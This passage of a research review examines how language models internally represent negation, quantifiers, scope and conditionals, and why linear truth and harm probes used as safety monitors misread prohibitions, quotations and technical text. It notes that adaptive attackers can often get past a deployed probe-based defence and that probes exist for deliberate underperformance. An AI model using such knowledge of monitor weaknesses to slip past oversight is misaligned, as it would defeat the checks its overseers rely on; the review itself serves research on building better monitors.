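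The test is unusually hard because many of these prompts have only one correct single-word answer. A model that answers "Paris" may be prioritizing accuracy over following the instruction. In ordinary requests, a model could usually avoid a word by rephrasing.

Prohibitions also tend to be longer or more awkwardly worded than commands, which can itself be a problem. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked models for answers of an exact length, using several equivalent wordings, and their figures in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording* are averages over eleven models.

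| Instruction | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |

Negation can't be the whole cause, because the double negative worked as well as the plain command. In a separate run with nine models, moving the number to the end of an affirmative sentence lowered success from 54.9% to 36.7%, almost as much as the "avoid" wording did. A study that compares "do X" and "do not do X" vectors would need similar controls.

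In *Syntactic Framing Fragility* (2026), open models disagreed 80% of the time with statements such as "They should NOT rob the store". This measures whether a model agrees with a statement about other people, not whether it obeys a prohibition. Elkins and Chun give the same caution about their own similar test.

### When a single shift is a poor approximation

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, treat steering as a change in the probability a model assigns to a concept before the prompt is taken into account. In their account, a steering vector changes the concept's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else) by the same amount for every input. Examples in the prompt also add to the log-odds. In five tests on Llama-3.1-8B, mostly about harmful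 or nihilistic personas, the predictions correlated at 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities.

This account helps explain why one strength rarely suits all inputs. If a vector lowers the log-odds of a behaviour by 3, a probability of 50% falls to 5%, but a probability of 95% falls only to 49%. Near a probability of 50%, a small change in strength can change behaviour abruptly.

The account also explains why the result of subtraction is hard to predict. Lowering the odds of "danger" raises the combined odds of everything else, including cheerfulness, silence and denial. The persona tests couldn't distinguish these because the model could answer only yes or no.

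Bigelow and colleagues chose behaviours that they expected steering to change. Braun tested 36 behaviours on Llama 2-7B-Chat, including some that steering barely affects. For each one, Braun made a vector from 250 pairs of answers and tried it on 500 new questions. On average, steering raised the score of the intended answer relative to its alternative, but it lowered this relative score on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours.

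Two measurements on the training data predicted which behaviours would be reliable: how far apart the positive and negative examples lie along the steering direction, relative to their spread, and whether the differences within individual pairs point in similar directions. A steering vector is the average of these differences, so conflicting ones cancel out. For the most reliable behaviours, a typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector, and for the least reliable it was more than four times as long. If all the differences had the same length, their average cosine with the steering vector would be about 0.5 for the most reliable behaviours and less than 0.25 for the least reliable.

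Braun compared seven ways of prompting for each behaviour, including explicit instructions and worked examples. Some made the differences within training pairs agree much more closely, but none gave consistently better steering, and the same behaviours remained difficult to steer. High agreement among training pairs is therefore a useful sign that a vector will work on new inputs, but it doesn't guarantee this.

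By this measure, negation looks well suited to a constant vector. Yoon and colleagues found that "not" shifts activations in nearly the same direction across questions, though they used a different model and kind of text from Braun. Reversing truth is the worst case, because true and false sentences need opposite shifts, which cancel out in a balanced set.

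## Quantifiers, scope and conditionals inside the model

Researchers have studied how language models internally represent "not" far more often than how they represent "exactly two", "every" or "if". Many studies of these other words record only a model's answers or next-word probabilities. Such results show whether a model can handle a quantifier or a condition, but a linear probe also needs the result to be in an activation, in a form that a weighted sum can read. Some experiments do examine activations, including work on counting, on tracking which property belongs to which thing, and on how one statement affects the apparent truth of the next. Direct evidence of this kind seems to be missing for scope.

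### Counting cities

The layer-by-layer tests in which truth probes inverted on "not" also included statements with "exactly". In the easiest version, Poulis and colleagues listed two cities, as in "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille". A harder version listed five cities, and the hardest listed six and covered two countries at once.

With two cities, "exactly 2" means "both", so the model can check one city and then the other, as it would for a statement joined by "and". A linear probe trained on these statements was almost perfect in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and it could read truth starting in early to middle layers, as with plain statements about cities. With five cities, truth became readable only in late layers. At layer 25, a probe trained on five-city lists had an AUROC of 0.82 on new five-city lists, compared with 0.57 for the probe trained on two-city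 lists.

The proofs about counts suggest why the two tasks differ. "Exactly 2 of 2" needs one threshold, since the count only has to be high enough. In the five-city task, the true count has to equal a stated number that varies between statements. Suppose a layer holds the true count c and the stated number k as separate contributions, and take four equally common cases:

| True count c | Stated number k | Statement | Linear score |
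|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | True | w₁ + w₂ + b |
| 2 | 2 | True | 2w₁ + 2w₂ + b |
| 1 | 2 | False | w₁ + 2w₂ + b |
| 2 | 1 | False | 2w₁ + w₂ + b |

The true statements have a total score of 3w₁ + 3w₂ + 2b, and so do the false ones, which makes this another case of XOR. A linear probe can succeed only if earlier layers have compared the two numbers, for example by computing

ReLU(c − k) + ReLU(k − c)

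which is zero when they match and positive otherwise. The AUROC of 0.82 suggests that Llama's late layers do part of this work, although some other cue in the lists may contribute.

The 0.57 may also have a simple explanation. In two-city lists, a statement is true when the cities fit the named country, so a probe can learn to measure that fit. In five-city lists, the fit is little help in judging whether the stated number is correct. A probe that measures it would therefore score close to chance, even if the model still represents where the cities are.

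Longer lists also make longer sentences, and Poulis and colleagues say they cannot rule out an effect of length. One of their follow-up experiments suggests that length is not the main reason the five-city task is harder. When they also trained and tested probes on lists of three and four cities, nearly all of the drop in performance came between two cities and three. If length were responsible, performance should have kept falling. But each of these probes was tested on the list length it was trained on, so length could still explain part of the failure to transfer from two cities to five.

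A cleaner experiment would keep the list at five cities and change only the quantifier. "At least k" remains linear even when k varies, because it only requires c − k ≥ 0. If the form of the quantifier is what matters, a probe should do well on "at least 2 of the following cities" and worse on "exactly 2", with the same cities and nearly the same number of words.

Arithmetic gave similar results. A probe trained on one operation, such as 37 + 15 = 52, did much worse on two operations and worse still on three. Training on two operations didn't help much, with an AUROC below 0.65 on three. Here too the longer problems take more steps and tokens, and Poulis and colleagues didn't check whether the model could answer correctly, so a poor probe result may mean that the model never computed the answer.

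### A count that can be read but not steered

All of this depends on whether activations contain a usable count. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan (2026) found that they do in simple cases, by asking models how many identical items a string contains. Every model whose limit they could determine eventually stopped counting correctly, half of them by about 50 items. Claude Fable 5 usually got the number right up to 317.

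Dai and Fan then fitted linear readouts in six open models with 20 to 120 billion parameters. They could read the count from the last token of the prompt at every depth they tested. For strings short enough for the model to count, the readout in early layers, rounded to a whole number, matched the true count 69 to 96% of the time. By the last layer, accuracy was 20 to 50 percentage points lower.

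Dai and Fan moved the last-token activation along the count direction to values that stood for other numbers, and at almost every layer they tried, all six models kept giving the original answer. The answer did change when they replaced the whole last-layer activation with one from a different prompt, and when they shifted activations along the count direction at the items themselves in the middle layers of three models. A probe can therefore decode the count at the last token, but the models don't use it in that form.

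A monitor could still apply a threshold to this count to decide whether "at least 20" is true. The count would be correct, but the model may not have used it to produce its answer. Counting identical letters is also easier than counting the poisonous berries in a bowl, where the model has to judge each berry before adding it to the total. Even with identical items, one leading model counted to 89 when commas separated them but only to 19 when section signs did.

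### "Most" and "few"

"Most", like "all", is a threshold on a weighted sum. If c of the m berries are poisonous, "most berries are poisonous" is true when 2c − m is greater than zero. A linear probe could therefore classify "most" statements as true or false if the layer holds both c and m. "Few" has no fixed threshold. On a flight with 200 passengers, 20 late passengers would count as few, but 20 deaths would not.

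The evidence on these words comes mainly from models' behaviour, and much of it is old. In 2022, Michaelov and Bergen reported that larger models handled "few" worse. They compared the probabilities a model gave to "mail" and "oil" after "Most postmen carry" and "Few postmen carry", and did the same for "almost all" and "almost no". A model passed the "few" test if it gave the unusual word, "oil", the higher probability.

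*Probing Quantifier Comprehension in Large Language Models* (Gupta, 2023) repeated the analysis without any quantifier and got almost the same curves. The test had mostly measured how strongly models associate postmen with mail, an association that grows with model size. Gupta then kept the final word fixed and changed only the quantifier. The share of cases in which the word's probability moved in the right direction rose with model size but peaked at about 61%, for the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3, compared with 50% for guessing.

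These models date from 2019 to 2022, so the 61% figure is weak evidence about current ones. The test also measures word prediction more directly than meaning. A model could interpret "few" correctly and still assign a low probability to "few postmen carry oil" because people rarely write such sentences.

More recent models still use some quantifiers differently from people. *Quantification and object perception* reports an experiment in six languages in which people and image-processing models described what proportion of the shapes they saw were squares.

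*Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models used "many" and "some" differently from humans in most of the languages and types of model, while the use of "a few" was closer to human usage in models without extended reasoning. Models and humans put the threshold for these words in different places, but this doesn't show whether the models' activations contain the proportion.

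### One sentence, two sets of permissions

Suppose a company's rules state that "Every user may not see the file". Write May(u) for "user u may see the file", ∀u for "for every user u" and ¬ for "not". The sentence then has two readings:

| Reading | Logical form | With three users, how many of the 8 possible settings fit? |
|---|---|---|
| No user may see the file | ∀u ¬May(u) | 1 |
| Not all users may see the file | ¬∀u May(u) | 7 |

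In the first reading "not" falls inside the scope of "every", and in the second "every" falls inside the scope of "not". (The sentence could also mean that users might fail to notice the file, but that reading isn't about permission.) An AI agent that gives two of the three users access complies with the second reading but breaks the rule twice under the first. The first reading is more cautious, because any setting that satisfies it also satisfies the second, but it would lock out people who need the file.

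The readings also differ in what they imply about a single user, such as Ana. The first makes "Ana may see the file" false, but the second does not determine whether it is true, so a probe that sorts statements into true and false has no correct label for it.

The same word order can allow more than one scope reading. *Quantifier Scope Ambiguities*, a survey of the linguistics, gives the example "In this office somebody speaks every official language of the UNO". This can mean that one person speaks all the languages or that the staff cover them between them, and an early theory that derived scope from surface structure couldn't account for both readings. The survey also contrasts "I demand that no one marry you", which forbids anyone to marry you, with a version in which the negation applies to the demanding, so that nothing is forbidden.

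Longer sentences can have a huge number of readings. *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity* (2023) cites a count by Koller and colleagues, who listed every ordering of scopes in a collection of analysed sentences. For 5% of the sentences, this produced at least 650,000 analyses. Many of these are equivalent, since swapping two "every"s doesn't change the meaning, but a separate direction for each reading would still be impractical. A model would need some reusable way of representing which word governs which.

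### Which reading do models choose?

*Stochastic LLMs do not Understand Language* (2023) points out that scope determines what a database should return. It describes a model that took "Every senator in a key electoral state voted for the amendment" to refer to a single state, although most people would think of several. The paper concludes that statistical models lack the background knowledge for such inferences.

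*Scope Ambiguities in Large Language Models* (2024) contradicts that conclusion. Kamath, Schuster and colleagues showed models an ambiguous sentence and two statements, each spelling out one reading. More than 90% of the time, the best models chose the reading that people prefer. Models may be able to get many of these items right just by knowing what usually happens in the world, so the result shows that they can reach the intended reading but not how they represent it.

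A second approach is to put the sentence after a story that fits only one reading. Fang, Li and Cong (2025), in *Quantifier Scope Interpretation in Language Learners and LLMs*, did this in English and Chinese with seven small models, and compared the results with judgments from native speakers and language learners. They measured surprisal, which is lower when a model finds a sentence more expected. These are the averages for the English version of LLaMA on English sentences:

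| Sentence | Each child climbs a different tree | One tree or one child throughout |
|---|---|---|
| Every child climbed a tree. | 3.1 | 3.4 |
| A child climbed every tree. | 4.4 − 0.4 = 4.0 | 4.4 |

For both sentences, people prefer the reading that follows the word order, so they take the second to be about one child. LLaMA's surprisal for that sentence was 0.4 lower after the story with several children, which Fang and colleagues treat as an unexpected preference for the inverse reading. But in both rows, surprisal is lower after the story in which "every" takes scope over "a" and each child has a tree. The same pattern would appear in a model that doesn't represent scope if such stories were simply a more natural lead-in for it.

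Overall, the models' responses were most like those of native English speakers and of English speakers learning Chinese. Chinese allows the inverse reading less readily than English does. Only the two BERT models reflected this difference for both sentence types, but they resembled people least on the overall measure. Fang and colleagues also asked a larger model, DeepSeek-R1, to rate how probable each sentence was after its story. It favoured the reading that follows the word order in 96.7% of Chinese cases and about 73% of English ones, which is closer to the human pattern.

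None of these experiments examined activations. Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, showed that probes on the activations of two early language models could recover the current state of objects in a story, such as whether a chest is empty. They noted that their tasks involved no interesting quantification and left it to future research. There still seems to be no published probe that separates two readings of the same scope-ambiguous sentence.

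Fang's materials would be a starting point, since each sentence appears after two different stories. A researcher could train a probe at the sentence's final full stop to tell which reading the story supports, then test it on new sentences. But the activation there can also carry information from the story, so the probe might detect that the story mentioned several trees instead of detecting scope. To check, the researcher could follow the same stories with an unambiguous sentence, such as "The children had fun". If the probe still distinguishes the stories, it is using information from the story. Pairs such as "not certain to hurt a child" and "certain not to hurt a child" avoid this problem because they need no story and contain the same words.

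### Binding vectors

There is much better evidence on the related question of binding, which is how a model keeps track of which property belongs to which person or thing when a text describes several. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, studied binding with short texts, such as one that places Alice in the French capital and Bob in the Thai capital. To say where Bob lives, the model must connect him with Thailand rather than France.

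Feng and Steinhardt proposed that the model adds a matching tag to the activations of things that belong together. Let f(x) be the vector for the content of a word. With e₁ and e₂ as the tags for names, and c₁ and c₂ as the corresponding tags for countries, the activations are

Alice: f(Alice) + e₁, France: f(France) + c₁

Bob: f(Bob) + e₂, Thailand: f(Thailand) + c₂

They call these tags binding vectors. To test the idea, they estimated the difference between the second tag and the first by averaging over many texts. They then added this difference to the first country's activation and subtracted it from the second's, which should swap the two tags. If the proposal is right, the model should now place Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. The table gives the share of LLaMA-30B's answers that still matched the original text.

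| Tags exchanged | Questions about the first person | Questions about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Countries only | 0% | 3% |
| Names only | 0% | 1% |
| Countries and names | 97% | 99% |
| Countries and names, using random vectors of the same length | 97% | 100% |

Swapping one set of tags reversed nearly every answer, and swapping both sets restored the original pairs, as expected if only the match between tags matters. Random vectors had no effect. These results are strong causal evidence, which most probe studies lack.

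The tags also transfer between subjects. With three people in the text, tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on the task about capitals, and tags from a task about fruit gave 80%, compared with 88% for the task's own tags and about 31% for random ones. The mechanism became more reliable as models grew, but Feng and Steinhardt found a question-answering task in which the model bound things in a different way.

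### Longer lists

Later work has complicated this account. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested nine models on lists with up to 20 groups of related things. In one example, the first text pairs Ann with ale, Joe with jam, Pete with pie and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about Tim. The second pairs Joe with ale, Ann with pie, Pete with jam and Tim with tea, and ends with a question about Ann. To find out what information the last token's activation carries just before the model retrieves its answer, the researchers copied that activation from the second text into the first and looked at the new answer.

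| What the copied activation points to | Answer in the first text |
|---|---|
| The second pair in the list | jam |
| Whatever belongs to Ann | ale |
| Pie itself | pie |

All three kinds of pointer affected the answer. Position worked well at the beginning and end of a list but poorly in the middle. With 20 groups, it explained only about 20% of a small Gemma model's behaviour in the middle of the list, and many other answers came from neighbouring groups. The models compensated by relying more on the other two pointers. A single tag for "second pair" therefore describes fairly well how the models handle short texts, but not how they handle a policy with 20 permissions.

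### What scope would need beyond binding

"Ana may enter the lab but not the vault" and "Ana may enter the vault but not the lab" contain the same words, including a single "not". To tell them apart, a model has to record which room the "not" applies to, much as it records that Thailand is paired with Bob.

Binding vectors also show why such a record can defeat a simple probe. If a monitor averages activations over all the tokens, it adds up the four vectors in the example about Alice and Bob. Exchanging the countries gives Thailand the tag c₁ and France the tag c₂, but the total stays the same:

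f(Alice) + f(Bob) + f(France) + f(Thailand) + e₁ + e₂ + c₁ + c₂

No probe, linear or otherwise, could recover who lives where from this total.

Reading the tokens separately is better but still not enough for a linear probe. Suppose each tag is +1 for the first pair or −1 for the second. A name and a country belong together when the product of their tags is +1, so deciding whether they match is again XOR. Attention can do this because it multiplies information from one token by information from another, and Feng and Steinhardt speculate that some attention heads compare binding vectors. A linear probe would have to read a later token, after attention has made the comparison. If the text contains no question about where Bob lives, the model may never make this comparison.

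A single activation sometimes records who did what to whom in a sentence. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) trained linear probes to recover a sentence's subject, verb and object from the activation at its full stop. It explains the probes' success with Smolensky's products of fillers and roles, and builds working probes directly from those products. A linear probe on such an activation could distinguish a guard hurting an intruder from an intruder hurting a guard.

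A shared tag isn't enough to represent scope, because scope has an order. Giving "not", "certain" and "hurt" the same tag would show that they belong together but not which is outermost. The binding experiments use names paired with countries, foods or shapes, and they don't test whether a model uses similar tags to link "not", "every" or "only" with the words they govern.

### Harm asserted, supposed and forbidden

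Conditionals raise a different problem, since the same dangerous clause can play several parts in a text.

| Text | What it does with the danger | What the reader should conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Gas is leaking into the cellar. | Asserts it | There is a leak now |
| If the valve is open, gas is leaking into the cellar. | Supposes it | Nothing yet, until someone checks the valve |
| If gas is leaking into the cellar, do not light the boiler. | Forbids an act under a condition | Lighting the boiler is forbidden if there is a leak |

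A harm monitor should usually treat these differently. The first text reports an emergency, and the other two could come from a safety manual.

Conditionals are easier than negation in one respect. In elementary logic, "if p, then h" is false only when p is true and h is false. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the conditional is true whenever h − p is at least zero, so a single threshold can decide it. But a monitor rarely needs to detect whether a conditional is true, since a manual's warning about what happens if a valve leaks is true even when nothing is leaking.

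Mixing "if" with "unless" produces an XOR again. In the earlier press example, whether to restart depends on the product of two signs, one for whether the guard is closed and one for whether the connecting word is "if" or "unless".

### How a premise moves a truth probe

Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024), in *Truth-value judgment in language models*, tested how a truth probe's score for a statement changes when another statement comes before it. They used four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters and two sets of texts. In one set, the model reads that it is looking at a picture. The text then gives a premise, for example that "Four children are playing in some water" is a correct description, followed by a hypothesis, that "The children are wet" is also correct. The other set uses school science questions, where the premises are general facts the model may already know.

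They also replaced "correct" with "incorrect" in the premise, replaced the whole premise with an unrelated one or random characters, or left it out. The table shows average scores for Llama-2-7B from logistic regression probes trained on texts that included the premises. A score of 0 means false and 1 means true.

| Texts | Relation to the premise | Premise called correct | Premise called incorrect | No premise |
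|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | Hypothesis follows | 0.92 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Science questions | Hypothesis conflicts | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| Pictures | Hypothesis follows | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.51 |
| Pictures | Hypothesis conflicts | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.51 |

When the text called a premise correct, the probe's scores moved in the right direction. In the picture texts, the model's only information about the picture comes from the text. Surprisingly, when the text called a premise like "Four children are playing in some water" an incorrect description, the probe still gave hypotheses like "The children are wet" an average score of 0.81. The premise's content affected the scores much more than whether the text accepted it.

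For the science questions, it can be reasonable for a model to discount the denial of a premise. If a text says it is incorrect that New York is in the northern hemisphere, a well-informed model may still represent the claim as true. Schouten and colleagues therefore defined two opposite standards, one for a model that accepts what the text says and one for a model that relies on its own assessment of the premise, and the scores fell between them. In another model, OLMo-7B, the instruction-tuned version was more sensitive in its later layers to whether the text affirmed or denied the premise. Prior knowledge doesn't justify discounting denials in the picture dataset. Part of the explanation there may be a known flaw in the dataset, which lets a classifier guess many labels from the hypothesis alone.

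Irrelevant text also changed the scores. With probes trained on hypotheses alone, an unrelated premise or random characters typically changed the score about as much as a relevant premise did. Training with premises reduced this effect, but irrelevant text still changed the score roughly half to three quarters as much as a relevant premise did. These figures ignore the direction of the change, so some of the shifts may cancel out on average, but that doesn't help a monitor that has to score each text separately.

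Such shifts can cause errors even when a probe ranks statements perfectly within each document. Suppose it scores a true statement +1 and a false one −1 in one document, while the context of a second document adds 3 to every score. The true statements score 1 and 4, and the false ones −1 and 2. The AUROC is 1 within each document but 0.75 across both, and a monitor with its threshold at zero would classify the false statement in the second document as true.

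*How Context Shapes Truth* (2026) studied the truth direction itself, with somewhat more favourable results. Adding context generally pushed true and false statements further apart, and in most cases relevant context changed the direction more than random context did. That comparison used only the last layer, while Schouten's probes read middle layers, and a change in direction is a different measure from a change in score, so this result and Schouten's can both be true.

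The model appears to use these directions when it relates one statement to another. In Llama-2-13B, Schouten and colleagues shifted the activations of affirmed premises towards "false" and then measured the probe's score for the hypothesis. As expected, scores fell for hypotheses that followed from the premise and rose for those that conflicted with it. The largest change was about 10 percentage points, so other information must also contribute.

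### From premises to "if"

Schouten's premises are all called either correct or incorrect. None is introduced as a supposition, so the experiments do not show how "if" affects a truth probe. But if a rejected premise can still raise the score of a statement that would follow from it, a supposed premise probably can too. For example, after "If the valve is open", a probe may score "gas is leaking into the cellar" as more likely to be true, even though the text never states that the valve is open.

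To test whether a probe tracks what a text claims or what would follow from its premise, a researcher could score the same hypothesis with four texts: one that asserts the premise, one that denies it, one that supposes it with "if" and one that leaves it out. A probe for what the text claims should give the hypothesis about the same score whether the premise is supposed or left out. A probe for what would follow from the premise should give it about the same score whether the premise is asserted or supposed. Both could be useful, but a monitor that treats the second kind of probe as the first will flag safety manuals, because they describe what would happen if something went wrong.

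The position of "if" also matters. In most models, tokens can't attend to later ones, so "Gas is leaking into the cellar if the valve is open" produces the same activations up to and including "cellar" as the plain assertion "Gas is leaking into the cellar". No probe can tell the two sentences apart at those tokens. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever any single token scores high enough will therefore treat both as reports of a leak, even if the model represents the condition correctly at later tokens.

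## What harm probes read when a sentence is negated or conditional

A harm probe can check every conversation for harmful requests at little cost because it uses activations the model already computes in order to answer. Having a second language model read every conversation can double the cost of running the service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that look for attempts to get help with cyberattacks from Gemini 2.5 Flash. The best probes classified prompts about as accurately as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when asked directly, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Google DeepMind drew on these findings when it deployed probes in public versions of Gemini.

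Cyberattacks are hard for probes to detect because attackers' requests closely resemble defenders' requests. Kramár and colleagues therefore included harmless prompts that look like attacks in the training data. They got the fewest errors by combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which did better than either alone, although the margins of error are wide. Prompts that score below the probe's lower threshold pass, those above its upper threshold count as attacks, and Flash judges only the ones in between, about 8% of the total. Attackers who adapt their prompts to this defence can still often get past it.

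### Four meanings of "harmful"

Training labels determine what a harm probe is trained to detect, and "harmful" can describe a topic, a request, an intention or an outcome. For example, if mixing two particular cleaning liquids releases a toxic gas, these four meanings can lead to different labels for questions about mixing them.

| Question to a model | Dangerous topic? | Asks for help with a harmful act? | Does the user mean harm? | Would a direct answer cause harm? |
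|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which cleaning liquids must I never mix? | Yes | No | No | No |
| How much of each liquid makes the strongest cleaner? | No | Yes, unknowingly | No | Yes |
| How can I poison my neighbour with cleaning liquids? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Kramár and colleagues label requests. Other researchers label whole conversations, statements about social groups or the model's replies, so two "harm probes" may detect quite different things.

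Adding "not" to a text doesn't change its topic, so a probe trained on topic labels can't show whether an instruction is safe to follow.

### How far the probes depend on wording

Wu and Wei found that 32 examples are nearly enough to train a probe on many public datasets, which suggests that probes trained on those datasets rely heavily on vocabulary. *The Illusion of Intent* tests this by removing the words that best predict the label. Across several language models, the AUROC of probes for malicious intent fell from 1.0 to below 0.10.

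This result is hard to interpret because deleting "bomb" from "How do I build a bomb?" also deletes the harm, so even a probe that understood the request perfectly should stop flagging it. An AUROC below 0.10 also means that the probe usually scored malicious prompts below harmless ones, whereas losing all the information would give an AUROC of about 0.5. Some remaining feature must therefore have pointed the wrong way. For example, if alarming words add 3 to a malicious prompt's score and the rest of its wording subtracts 1, the prompt scores 2 with those words and −1 without them, which is below a harmless prompt that scores 0.

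The paper's other test uses malicious and benign prompts that share vocabulary but differ in intent, with no deletion. Standard probes had trouble with these prompts too. Training on such pairs helped substantially, but only in a pilot study.

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes to separate malicious requests from ordinary instructions, then had GPT-4o turn the malicious requests into harmless ones with the same structure. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes still labelled 63 to 92% of these harmless requests as malicious. When GPT-4o paraphrased the harmless requests from two of the datasets, the rate fell to between 0 and 17%.

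A list of alarming words can't explain those false alarms, because the word "bomb" was no longer there. The probes had apparently learned how malicious requests are typically phrased. They also reacted to vocabulary, flagging 40 to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, a benchmark with questions such as "How to kill a Python process". They missed most malicious requests from datasets not used in their training.

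Much of this failure comes from the training data, because a probe trained on malicious and ordinary requests can use any difference between the two sets. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) reports better results with probes trained on XSTest itself, where alarming words occur in both safe and unsafe prompts. In four model families, the probes had an AUROC of 0.878 to 0.931, compared with 0.728 for the best text-only classifier. The activations therefore contained information about harm beyond the words themselves. But on OR-Bench, another set of harmful-sounding prompts, the probes' AUROC was only 0.669 to 0.840, and at their default threshold they flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless prompts.

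XSTest tests negation less than one might expect. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) presents a dedicated safety model that wrongly flags only 4% of XSTest's harmless prompts. The paper gives the example "How can I not bomb the test at school?", which is harmless because "bomb" here means "fail". The question would still be harmless without the "not", so a classifier can get it right while ignoring negation.

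Probes for other behaviours also depend on evidence in the text. *Linear probes rely on textual evidence* examines probes for sycophancy, bias and deliberate underperformance. Filtering out the text that revealed the behaviour lowered their AUROC by 8 to 38 points.

### False alarms on technical text

Monitors that score a conversation as it unfolds have a related problem, because a few alarming tokens can decide the outcome. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, studied conversations about chemical and biological weapons, where scientists and attackers use the same terms. Earlier developers had added plenty of harmless scientific text to the training data, but false alarms persisted. He, Sel and colleagues attribute this to how the probes combine scores, which gives most weight to the highest ones.

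The probe from He and colleagues averages scores over windows of 16 tokens and then averages the eight highest windows. Suppose a lecture on toxins has window scores of 9, 1, 1 and 1, and a harmful conversation has scores of 5, 5, 4 and 4. The lecture looks worse if only the highest windows are compared, at 9 to 5, but averaging all four windows puts the harmful conversation ahead, at 4.5 to 3. During training, the researchers also penalised uneven scores within harmless conversations. With the threshold set to flag 1% of harmless conversations, the probe caught about 36% more harmful ones than strong earlier probes.

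Averaging scores across windows works better for isolated technical terms than for warnings. A safety notice with "do not" in every line keeps naming dangerous acts, so a probe that detects only the topic will give many of the notice's windows high scores, and averaging them will not correct the error.

### The two-by-two safety test

Testing whether a probe detects danger or only a dangerous topic requires texts that endorse an act and texts that prohibit it, for both harmful and harmless acts. The table shows how a pure topic detector would perform.

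| | The text endorses the act | The text prohibits the act |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful act | "Mix the two cleaning liquids." Dangerous, and the detector flags it | "Do not mix the two cleaning liquids." Safe, but the detector flags it |
| Harmless act that protects people | "Check the gas tap." Safe, and the detector passes it | "Do not check the gas tap." Dangerous, but the detector passes it |

The harmless act has to be a protective one. If it were neutral, such as opening a biscuit tin, prohibiting it would be safe, and only one of the four texts would be dangerous. A linear probe can pick out that text by adding a score for the act's harmfulness to a score for endorsement and flagging only texts where both are high. Prohibiting a protective act is dangerous, so using one makes two of the four texts dangerous and turns the task into XOR.

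Ordinary benchmarks contain few prohibitions, which hides the detector's errors. Suppose 1,000 texts include 480 that endorse harmful acts, 480 that endorse protective ones, and 20 prohibitions of each kind. The detector gets 960 right, and its AUROC is 0.96. More generally, let q be the share of prohibitions among both the dangerous and the safe texts:

- In (1 − q)² of the pairs of a dangerous and a safe text, neither is a prohibition and the detector ranks them correctly.
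- In 2q(1 − q) of the pairs, one is a prohibition. The scores tie, which counts as half.
- In q² of the pairs, both are prohibitions and the order is wrong.

AUROC = (1 − q)² + q(1 − q) = 1 − q

With equal numbers in all four cells, the AUROC falls to 0.5.

Real probes have similar scores on ordinary benchmarks. Sim and Park (2026), in *Geometry-Lite*, tested probes on nine language models and seven safety benchmarks, and the best probe had an average AUROC of 0.955. They warn that easy prompts with obviously harmful words dominate this average. On three benchmarks chosen in advance as harder, the same probe scored 0.883. A score of 0.955 doesn't rule out that the probes detect only topics, though these figures don't show that they do.

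### Negated hate in HateCheck

Tests of hate speech filters have already covered all four cells. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2020) wrote 3,728 short test cases for *HateCheck* and ran them on two classifiers built from BERT and two commercial products, Perspective and SiftNinja. The table gives the percentage of cases each system classified correctly, with X standing for a group such as women or immigrants.

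| Kind of statement | Correct label | First BERT model | Second BERT model | Perspective | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain hate, "I hate X" | Hateful | 89 | 91 | 99 | 8 |
| Negated hate, "No X deserves to die" | Not hateful | 13 | 12 | 4 | 96 |
| Plain praise, "I love X" | Not hateful | 22 | 53 | 54 | 100 |
| Negated positive statement, "X lives do not matter" | Hateful | 85 | 61 | 96 | 3 |

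SiftNinja's 96% on negated hate looks excellent until one sees that it also missed 92% of plain hate. It simply flagged very little.

Perspective's results fit a filter that adds points for hostile words and more points for "not", rather than a topic detector, which would have let "X lives do not matter" pass. Such a filter catches hateful statements with or without "not" and can pass plain praise, but it gives negated hate the highest score. It gets three of the four XOR cells right, which is the most that a sum of separate contributions can do. Perspective also flagged nearly half of the plain praise, so the name of a group apparently added points too.

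Quotation caused similar errors. Perspective correctly passed only 16% of posts that quoted hate to denounce it. All of these products and models are old, and they classify text rather than a chatbot's activations. HateCheck's design is more useful today than its scores because it reports results separately for each kind of statement.

### Polarity-aware probing

Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, come closest to running such a test on activations. They studied 16 models, from small ones such as GPT-2 to versions of Llama 3 and Gemma 2 with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Their materials pair harmful statements about social groups with safe ones, such as "Black people are inferior" with "Black people are not inferior".

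They used contrast-consistent search, which looks for a truth direction without labels. It adds "Yes" or "No" to the end of each statement and trains a linear probe to give the two versions opposite scores, at least one of them confident. Each pair of a safe and a harmful statement then has four scores between 0 and 1: s⁺ and s⁻ for the safe statement followed by "Yes" and "No", and h⁺ and h⁻ for the harmful one.

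The first metric, the contradiction index, measures how far the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

CI = s⁺h⁺ + s⁻h⁻

The second, polar consistency, checks whether agreeing with one statement gets the same score as disagreeing with the other:

PC = ½[(s⁺ − h⁻)² + (s⁻ − h⁺)²] × sign(s⁺ − h⁺) × sign(h⁻ − s⁻)

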